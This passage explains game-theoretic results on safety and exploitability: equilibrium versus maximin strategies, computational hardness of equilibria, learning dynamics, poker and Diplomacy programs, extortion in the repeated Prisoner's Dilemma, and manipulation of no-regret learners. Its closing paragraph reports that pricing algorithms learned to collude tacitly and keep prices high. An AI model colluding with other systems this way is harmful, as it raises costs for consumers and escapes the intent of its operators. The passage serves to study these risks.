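They also describe a tennis server who chooses left or right on each serve and can use only a few truly random bits. The receiver can try to predict the serves, but that takes effort. If the server stretches the random bits with a good enough pseudorandom generator, the effort of predicting outweighs the expected gain, so the receiver does best not to try. A receiver with unlimited computing power, for whom computation took no effort, would beat the same server.

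### Safety relative to the opponent

In matching pennies, a player who can toss a fair coin every round is safe against any opponent. If a player doesn't have enough randomness to do this, their safety can depend on how their abilities compare with the opponent's.

Budinich and Fortnow showed that extra computing time can make up for missing randomness. If a player's seed has only M log₂ n bits, there are n^M possible seeds, and an opponent with enough polynomial time can test them all. But if the opponent's running time is capped at n^k and M is large enough compared with k, the player can use a pseudorandom generator that takes more time to run than the opponent has, and neither side can gain much by switching strategy. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved by much smaller circuits. The same player becomes exploitable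 if the opponent's time limit rises far enough.

A large enough advantage in memory can remove the need for randomness. Neyman proved that if n is much larger than m log m, some fixed sequence of n moves, repeated forever, secures close to the game's value against every machine with m states, even if the opponent knows the sequence when choosing a machine. An opponent with enough memory to record the sequence could win every later round of matching pennies. So a player can be safe against all weaker opponents and still be completely exploitable by a stronger one. An agent whose abilities grow won't necessarily become safer if its opponents' abilities grow too.

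These theorems don't give the threshold for real systems, because most of them describe what happens as n grows without limit. With δ = 1/2, for example, Budinich and Fortnow's theorem allows 1,000 random bits for a million rounds, but only if a million is "sufficiently large". The theorem doesn't establish whether it is, or whether any particular generator is secure.

The theorems also concern which strategies players can carry out, not which ones they will find. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and his players can consider every machine up to a given size. A real program could have enough memory and computing power to play a safe strategy and still play an exploitable one, because neither its designers nor its training produced anything better.

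## What is proved for more players or partly shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also safe. This stops being true when the players' interests partly coincide or a third player joins. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but a player who follows one may get much less than another strategy would have guaranteed.

### Equilibrium strategies that guarantee too little

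Monica and Gary, the couple choosing an evening out, have these payoffs, with Monica's first:

| | Gary: movie | Gary: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Monica: movie** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Monica: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the equilibrium where both randomize, Monica's probabilities must make Gary indifferent between the two options. If she goes to the movie with probability p, Gary's expected payoff is p from the movie and 2(1 − p) from football. These are equal at p = 2/3. By the same reasoning, Gary goes to the movie with probability 1/3, and each player's expected payoff is 2/3. The next table compares Monica's equilibrium mix with her maximin strategy.

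| Monica's chance of choosing the movie | If Gary picks movie | If Gary picks football | Against Gary's equilibrium mix | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (equilibrium) | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 (maximin) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | **2/3** |

Monica's equilibrium mix guarantees her only half as much as her maximin strategy and earns no more against an equilibrium opponent. Her equilibrium probabilities depend entirely on Gary's payoffs, because they are chosen to keep him indifferent between his strategies. Keeping him indifferent would also protect her in a zero-sum game, where his payoffs are hers with the sign reversed, but it does not protect her in this game.

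Monica might reply that she would rather coordinate on one of the joint outings, which pay her at least 1. That way out doesn't exist in a game from Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), which Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, works through:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly and has an expected payoff of 2/3, but the even mix guarantees only 1/2. Playing the top row with probability 1/3 guarantees 2/3. Similarly, the column player's equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of 1/2 but guarantees only 1/3, while an even mix guarantees 1/2.

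*Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that Aumann and Maschler didn't know what to recommend in such games but thought maximin seemed preferable. Aumann was firmer in 1985, remarking that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026). The difficulty with his position is that when both players use maximin, they have reason to switch strategies. If the column player mixes evenly for safety, the row player can earn 1 by always playing the top row.

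Suppose the column player's equilibrium mix gives the row player the same expected payoff from every row, and the row player's maximin mix earns the same expected payoff against every column. When the players use these two mixes, the row player's expected payoff is both the equilibrium payoff and the maximin guarantee, so the two must be equal. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, reports that maximin strategies match the equilibrium payoff in this way under fairly general conditions, in games whose equilibrium uses every action.

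Playing for the worst case can also be far too cautious. Ismail takes a game like Aumann and Maschler's, in which the players can guarantee themselves payoffs of 3 and 4, and gives each player an extra option. Using it gives a payoff of 0 and pushes an opponent who plays anything else slightly below 0. The extra option is the maximin strategy, because nothing else guarantees as much as 0. But the column player would have to give up a payoff of 4 to do the harm that the row player is guarding against. Only a spiteful or very confused opponent would do that, whereas an opponent in a zero-sum game always wants to hurt the player.

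Hargreaves Heap and Seven compared the payoffs from maximin and equilibrium strategies. In one of their games, two maximin players average 6.125 each and two equilibrium players average 5.75. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player gets 5.625. The maximin strategy guarantees 5.5, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5. Across all symmetric games with three options per player and strictly ranked outcomes, they found that neither rule did better on balance. So outside zero-sum games, a more capable player doesn't have one obvious strategy to aim for, even when the equilibrium is unique.

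### Choosing among equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, the players also need to pick the same one. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a game in which each player can guarantee a payoff of 2, and the two equilibria have payoffs (4, 2) and (3, 5). If each player picks an equilibrium by tossing a coin, their choices differ half the time and both get nothing. Each player then averages 1.75, less than the 2 they could have guaranteed.

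Game theorists have proposed various rules for equilibrium selection, the problem of deciding which equilibrium to play. Suppose two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who tries alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Payoff dominance selects the stag, because both hunters get more. Risk dominance selects the hare, because against a partner equally likely to do either, hunting hare yields 3 and hunting stag averages 2. Neither rule can choose between Monica and Gary's two outings, which are mirror images, so they need something from outside the payoffs, such as a habit of taking turns.

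More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead players to an equilibrium. The online essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives conditions under which highly rational players can deduce and play one, but notes that it is still unclear which they would choose when there are several.

More players make the problem worse. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of players who each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and rotating it gives another, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes a spot from it, their spots will almost never be evenly spaced.

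### Two players against a third

With three players, an equilibrium strategy can fail to protect its user even when the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each show heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them, and nobody pays if all three match. If all three toss fair coins, each averages zero. Nobody gains by changing alone, because either choice carries a 1/4 chance of losing 2 and a 1/2 chance of winning 1. These are Cara's payoffs:

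| Cara | Ann and Ben both show heads | Ann and Ben both show tails | Ann and Ben differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Tails | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If Ann and Ben make sure they always match, Cara loses 1 point a round on average by playing her equilibrium strategy, and they gain half a point each. She can avoid this if they always show heads, because she can notice and show heads too, but if they follow a random sequence that only they know, she loses 1 point a round on average whatever she does.

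The most Cara can guarantee is therefore −1. But if Ann and Ben have to randomize separately and Cara knows their probabilities, she always has a reply that averages at least zero. The minimax theorem makes these two numbers equal for two players, but they differ here because Ann and Ben can't act like a single opponent unless they share a secret.

A player can cause this harm without intending to. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) studied a miniature poker game with four cards and one round of betting in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*. They found a family of equilibria in which one player can shift winnings from the second player to the third while still playing an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium player's winnings can therefore depend on another player's choice, even when that choice doesn't affect the other player's own winnings.

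### A unique equilibrium that is bad for everyone

Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveller's Dilemma in 1994, with a story about two travellers claiming compensation for identical lost luggage. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, retell it as a game between two agents who provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. Both agents receive that lower number, and whoever chose it gets a bonus of 4. If they tie, each gets 2. Part of the payoff table looks like this:

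| | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **1** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| **6** | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 8, 8 | 10, 6 |
| **7** | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 6, 10 | 9, 9 |

If both choose 7, each does better by dropping to 6. If both choose 6, each does better by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0. Higher numbers can't be part of a mixed equilibrium either. Let h be the highest number that either player ever chooses, and suppose it is above 0. If the opponent also sometimes chooses h, switching from h to h − 1 loses nothing against lower numbers and gains 1 against h. If the opponent's highest number is lower than h, switching to that number gains 2 whenever the opponent chooses it. In both cases h isn't a best response, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and receive 2.

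The maximin strategy is also 0, which guarantees 2. The equilibrium strategy is therefore also the safe one, and when both players use it, each gets 2 points when 9 were available. Conitzer and Oesterheld stress that the service is the worst possible even though the agents' interests are almost the same as those of the people they serve, who care only about quality. They add that typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff would converge to this outcome. Agents that learned the game less thoroughly would probably score higher.

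### How hard equilibria are to compute

Nash's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no quick way to find one. Linear programming finds one quickly in two-player zero-sum games. For other games, the main evidence that finding one is hard involves PPAD, a class of search problems in which a simple argument about paths guarantees that a solution exists.

The typical problem in PPAD is End-of-Line. It concerns a network in which every point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. The solver starts at a point with an arrow out and none in. The network is finite and the path from that point can't loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find a point where a path ends, or another point where one starts. A short program computes the arrows at any point, so a network with 2^100 points can have a brief description, but following the path could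 take up to 2^100 steps.

A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes proofs that finding a near-equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players, if the permitted gain from switching strategies has to shrink as an inverse power of the game's size. The result also holds for three-player zero-sum games, because adding a third player who makes no choices and absorbs the others' gains and losses turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one.

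Nobody has proved that problems in PPAD lack fast algorithms, and doing so would also settle whether P equals NP. Cryptography provides separate evidence that PPAD is hard. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive this hardness from assumptions used in encryption, such as the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors.

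Fast algorithms do exist if the players accept a large fixed error. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, these are the guarantees that Deng and colleagues report, or that follow from a rule they describe for adding a player:

| Players | Gain from switching that may remain |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.75 |

An outcome is hardly an equilibrium if a player could still gain 0.75 out of a possible 1 by switching strategies. Finding one with a smaller fixed error takes longer. In a two-player game with N options each, some near-equilibrium has each player mixing over only about (log N)/ε² options, where ε is the most either player could gain by switching. Trying all such mixtures takes N^O((log N)/ε²) steps, which is more than any fixed power of N but much less than 2^N.

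### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Several proofs that no much faster method exists rely on relatives of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so its refutation in October 2026 raises the question of which still hold. ETH stated that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, takes time exponential in n. OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm runs in about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) time, only slightly below exponential. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, results derived from ETH may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them.

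PPAD-hardness does not rely on ETH, so the result for very accurate equilibria is unaffected. Rubinstein's 2016 result, the main lower bound for fixed errors, assumes PPAD-ETH, a separate hypothesis that End-of-Line takes roughly exponential time. Under that assumption, for some fixed error, two-player games require about as much time as trying all small mixtures. Deng and colleagues extend this to every fixed error below 1 for games with enough players, even if some players can be far from a best response. They note that the new 3-SAT algorithms don't directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its original wording allows savings of that size.

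*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) proves how the required time grows as the permitted error shrinks. It assumes PPAD-ETH and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which states that equilibrium-like problems stay hard even if a solution may violate a small share of the conditions. OpenAI has announced a proof of PCP for PPAD, but *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats it as an assumption. If OpenAI's proof is correct, the first paper's result needs only PPAD-ETH.

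*Approximating the best Nash equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2015) proves a bound that does assume ETH itself. It shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a near-equilibrium that is also nearly the best for the players as a group would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n steps. The new algorithms are much slower than that. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out any running time of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for fixed ε > 0. This hypothesis also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the near-equilibrium problem, so the result still holds in a slightly weaker form.

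All these results concern the hardest games of a given size. They don't show that a particular game, such as six-player poker, is among them.

### Learning rules that can't always reach equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that when players don't know each other's payoffs, no smooth, deterministic rule for adjusting their strategies reaches equilibrium in every game. This holds even if they know their own payoffs and see everyone's current strategies. Players who can't compute an equilibrium therefore can't rely on such a rule to find one. Their examples include three-player games with two options per player and a single equilibrium, so the failure isn't caused by having to choose among several equilibria.

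Players can overcome this with randomness and a little memory. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell described players who repeat their move if no one changed moves between the last two rounds and their own move was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Such players eventually settle on a pure equilibrium if the game has one. But this is blind search and may take a very long time. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Babichenko and Rubinstein that, in some games with two options per player, the communication needed to find even a rough equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players.

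Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, removed the restriction on what players know and considered any continuous rule that turns the players' current strategies into their next ones. They proved that for some games, no such rule can both leave every equilibrium unchanged and lead to an equilibrium from every other starting point. The games in this proof have finely balanced payoffs that a small change would upset. However, they proved a similar result for near-equilibria with a small enough permitted error, and it covers enough games that random payoffs would sometimes produce one.

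Populations in nature may also never settle. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange by sneaking past them, so the proportions keep cycling.

Learning can reach a weaker target, correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. Monica and Gary could toss one coin together and go to the movie on heads and football on tails. Each would average 1.5, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. One kind of regret is how much more a player would have earned by replacing one of their moves with another throughout. Sorin explains that if all players use a rule that removes this regret, the overall pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. That set contains every Nash equilibrium and usually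 much more. In two-player zero-sum games, rules based on regret lead to safe strategies.

In the comments on *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, a reply from the essay's side concedes that failures by simple learners are not a compelling argument against highly rational agents reaching equilibrium. It cites Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 proof that rational players in a repeated game come to play close to equilibrium, provided their initial beliefs are suitably compatible. That is a fair point about learning rules, but the computational problem remains because a rational agent still has to work out its strategy. The required compatibility of beliefs also already provides some of the coordination.

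### Poker and Diplomacy

A program can play well without any of the missing guarantees. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned a basic strategy by self-play and refined it during each hand by searching ahead. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

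These results measure average strength. They don't establish how Pluribus would do against two opponents secretly working together, which the rules of poker forbid. Poker also gives players few chances to help each other, so it matters less than in many games whether everyone is playing the same equilibrium.

The standard poker algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but has no such guarantee with three players. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) tested it on a much smaller poker game, three-player Kuhn poker with five cards instead of the usual four. An exact method had solved the four-card game in 1.1 seconds but failed to solve the five-card game in eight hours. Counterfactual regret minimization did extremely well for several hundred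 iterations and then got significantly worse.

Ganzfried's own method repeatedly adjusts all the strategies to reduce the total that players could gain by switching. It improved more slowly but almost steadily, and after 20,000 rounds no player could gain more than 0.0016 by switching alone. Ganzfried calls the most any player could gain this way exploitability. It measures distance from equilibrium, and even when it is zero, a player can still be harmed by two opponents who change strategy together.

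Diplomacy, with its shifting alliances, depends much more on shared expectations. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown (2021) trained a program called DORA to play the version in which players can't talk, using only self-play and no human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, where interests are opposed. In the full game, its play was incompatible with that of programs that had learned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and suggested that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play. Because DORA's partners in this test were programs imitating people, the result is indirect evidence about people.

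The same group then used human games to select the equilibrium. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program, Diplodocus, to pursue high payoffs, with a penalty for straying from moves that people would be likely to make. Two versions finished first and third in the ratings of a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Further self-play could have made DORA better at its own conventions, but it could have learned which conventions people used only from data about people.

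## Repeated games and learning rules that can be manipulated

When the same players meet many times, each can reward or punish the other's earlier actions. This makes far more outcomes possible in equilibrium, and it gives opponents a chance to manipulate a player who follows a known rule. It also becomes less clear what "unexploitable" should mean.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma usually has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

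| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Defecting also guarantees at least 1, and no other choice guarantees as much.

If the game has no known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium too. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who defects gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Defecting therefore gives no overall advantage if the player values each round at least half as much as the one before it.

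The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone published it, generalizes this. If the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium for any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than 1, the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to. The players could average 3 each, or 2.5 each by taking turns to defect, or 3.7 and 1.9. We therefore learn little about how well either player is doing from knowing that they are in equilibrium.

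In a zero-sum game, scoring well and holding the opponent down are the same thing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they are not. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table shows the average payoff per round to the strategy named in each row, over a long match:

| | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
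|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A player who always defects never scores less than the opponent, but two such players average only 1 point per round, compared with 3 for two tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat, however, never finishes ahead of any opponent. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search through deterministic strategies that base each move on the previous three rounds. A tiny fraction of them cooperate fully with copies of themselves and also never lose to any opponent in the long run. A strategy's average score also depends on who else is playing. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well across the different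 kinds of tournament.

### Extortion

Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' scores almost level whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also enforce an unequal split. A player's surplus is the amount by which their average payoff exceeds 1, the payoff from mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 3 always keeps their own surplus at three times the opponent's.

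The strategy only needs to remember the last round. After each of the four possible outcomes, the extortioner cooperates with a fixed probability:

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move | Own surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
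| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change from the extortioner's last move to their chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because counting from the second round instead of the first barely changes the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. The extortioner has chosen the probabilities so that each number in the last column is exactly 26 times the change. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's. Press and Dyson derived this with determinants, and so called the family "zero-determinant" strategies. Tit-for-tat also belongs to it, with a factor of 1 instead of 3.

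Against an opponent who always cooperates, the match moves between the first and third rows. The extortioner switches to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so they cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds and defect in 4/11. The payoffs are:

- Extortioner: (7/11 × 3) + (4/11 × 5) = 41/11, about 3.73
- Opponent: (7/11 × 3) + (4/11 × 0) = 21/11, about 1.91

The averaging argument holds however the opponent plays, so even with a longer memory or a cleverer plan, the opponent can only move both scores along the same line, from 1 each up to 3.73 for the extortioner and 1.91 for itself. A higher extortion factor raises the extortioner's best score, though never above 13/3, and pushes the opponent's best score towards 1, which leaves the opponent little reason to cooperate.

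### Replies to extortion

Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy in the direction that raised its own score. Against a fixed extortioner with a factor of 5, this opponent ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94.

An opponent who realizes they are being extorted can refuse by always defecting, which reduces both players' payoffs to 1 a round. With an extortion factor of 3, this lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so an extortioner who is still paying attention has good reason to offer a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing is futile if the extortioner has fixed their strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone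 to lunch".

Extortion also does badly once it becomes common. When two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's surplus. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each averages 1 point a round. An extortioner also averages 1 against a tit-for-tat player, whose strategy equalizes their scores. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a lone extortioner therefore earns 1 a round while the others earn about 3. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that among players who always defect, an extortioner does no worse than anyone else and can spread by chance. But once extortioners are common, a newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91 while they earn about 1 from each other. The "evolutionary opponent" in Press and Dyson's title is a single player adapting to a fixed extortioner, and their result doesn't mean that natural selection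 favors extortion.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory study by Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated with extortionate programs only half as often as with generous ones, so the generous programs earned more. The 2015 paper reports the opposite result and suggests that participants in the earlier study may have had too little opportunity to learn.

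### Imitation

Copying an opponent can also be hard to beat. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a market where two firms each choose how much to produce. On average, the people easily beat every learning program except the one that copied whichever player had just earned more.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, call a strategy essentially unbeatable if no opponent's total lead can ever exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. They proved that tit-for-tat has this property in exactly those symmetric two-player games where each action x has a number f(x) and a player's lead in a round is the difference between the two actions' numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, f is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Suppose the opponent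 plays x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, and the tit-for-tat player opens with y. The opponent's total lead is

[f(x₁) − f(y)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(x_T) − f(x_{T−1})] = f(x_T) − f(y)

The tit-for-tat player copies the opponent's previous move each round, so when the score differences are added up over all rounds, the middle terms cancel and only the lead from a single round remains.

All symmetric games with two actions fit this description, as do several standard models of competition between firms, but rock-paper-scissors does not. If the tit-for-tat player opens with rock, an opponent who keeps cycling through paper, scissors and rock, in that order, wins every round. A more cautious imitator, who copies the opponent only when the opponent has just done better, can lose without limit only if the game contains a similar cycle, in which every action loses to another action in the cycle.

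This guarantee limits the gap between the players' scores, but not how low both scores can be. In the game of chicken, two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose the cautious imitator opens by swerving and the opponent always goes straight. The imitator falls 3 points behind in the first round, then copies the opponent, and both get 0 in every later round. The opponent's lead stays at 3, but the imitator could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by always swerving.

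### Steering a learner

Many programs learn during play by tracking which actions would have done best so far. A learning rule is no-regret if the player's average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the opponent does. One popular example, exponential weights, gives an action a higher probability the more it would have earned in the past. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) gives an upper bound of 2h√(ln k / n) on its average regret, for k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h.

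A no-regret learner is safe in the long run in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games an opponent who knows its learning rule may be able to profit from it. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn by committing to one mixed strategy and letting the learner find its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild assumptions an opponent can always earn almost this much against a no-regret learner. A learner is manipulable if the opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing strategy during play.

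Their example is a game with these payoffs, the opponent's first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The paper uses a small positive number where the table has 0.1.) The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which gives the opponent −2. If the opponent commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives them more than 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

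Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for about 550 rounds, then Right for the remaining 450. Middle is the best reply throughout the second half, but the learner never plays it because it did poorly in the first half. The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole match. The learner earns a total of 0, the same as the best single action would have earned, so its regret is zero.

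Always picking the action with the highest total so far is not a no-regret rule, because some opponents can make it lose every round. But the proof covers every "mean-based" learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total is well behind the best, and this includes no-regret rules such as exponential weights. The manipulation works only in games where the learner has at least three actions and the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

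*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) had found the same weakness in repeated sales to a buyer whose valuation of the item varies at random from round to round. If the buyer uses a mean-based rule, the seller can extract nearly all of the items' value to the buyer, more than the best one-shot auction would raise. The paper also constructs a different no-regret rule that holds the seller to about the one-shot amount.

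### Swap regret

In the example, the learner's regret was zero because regret compares the whole record with a single alternative. Swap regret is a stricter measure. It groups the rounds by the action the learner played, finds the best replacement for each group separately, and adds up the gains. The learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in the 450 rounds when it played Right, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round.

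A learner whose swap regret shrinks to zero can't be manipulated in this way. In the rounds where it plays some action b, the opponent plays some mix of their own actions. The learner would gain almost nothing by replacing b in those rounds, so b must be close to a best response to that mix. The opponent could have committed to the same mix from the start, so their average score in those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. The same is true for each of the learner's other actions, and therefore for the whole match.

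Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that only rules with low swap regret are safe from manipulation in every game. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) adds that an opponent's best long-run plan against a learner with low swap regret is to play their Stackelberg strategy every round.

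This protection can be slow to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which a tiny mistake by the learner greatly benefits the opponent. If the mistake lowers the learner's payoff by 0.01 and raises the opponent's by 1, a learner whose regret has fallen to 0.001 a round may still be giving the opponent an extra 0.1 a round. Hartline also reports that games with private information or several stages require stronger versions of swap regret.

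A strategic opponent, such as the owner of a marketplace, may be able to manipulate a group of independent learners, such as its sellers, even if every learner has vanishing swap regret. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) found learning rules that prevent this without shared randomness, provided that all the learners follow them, but the rules require computing a Nash equilibrium in every round. They proved that no polynomial-time no-regret rules can give the same protection in all games unless every problem in PPAD, the class discussed earlier, has a fast randomized algorithm.

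A learner that resists manipulation may also earn little. Regret calculations take the opponent's moves as given, and against any given move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating. A no-regret learner must therefore end up defecting almost always. It will not give in to an extortioner, but it will average only 1 when it could have averaged 1.91, and two such learners will also average 1 each. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) examines when a player would do better to abandon this kind of learning. If one player keeps swap regret low, the other can secure their own Stackelberg value by switching to a commitment, so two players with low swap regret are in a stable position only if each already earns about their Stackelberg value.

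### Pricing algorithms

Firms that set prices repeatedly face something like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each gains by undercutting but all earn more if prices stay high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such a market with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Each seller's program could see the previous round's prices. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude, but they learned to charge more than the one-shot equilibrium price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Hartline points out that someone inspecting the source code would find no intent to collude.

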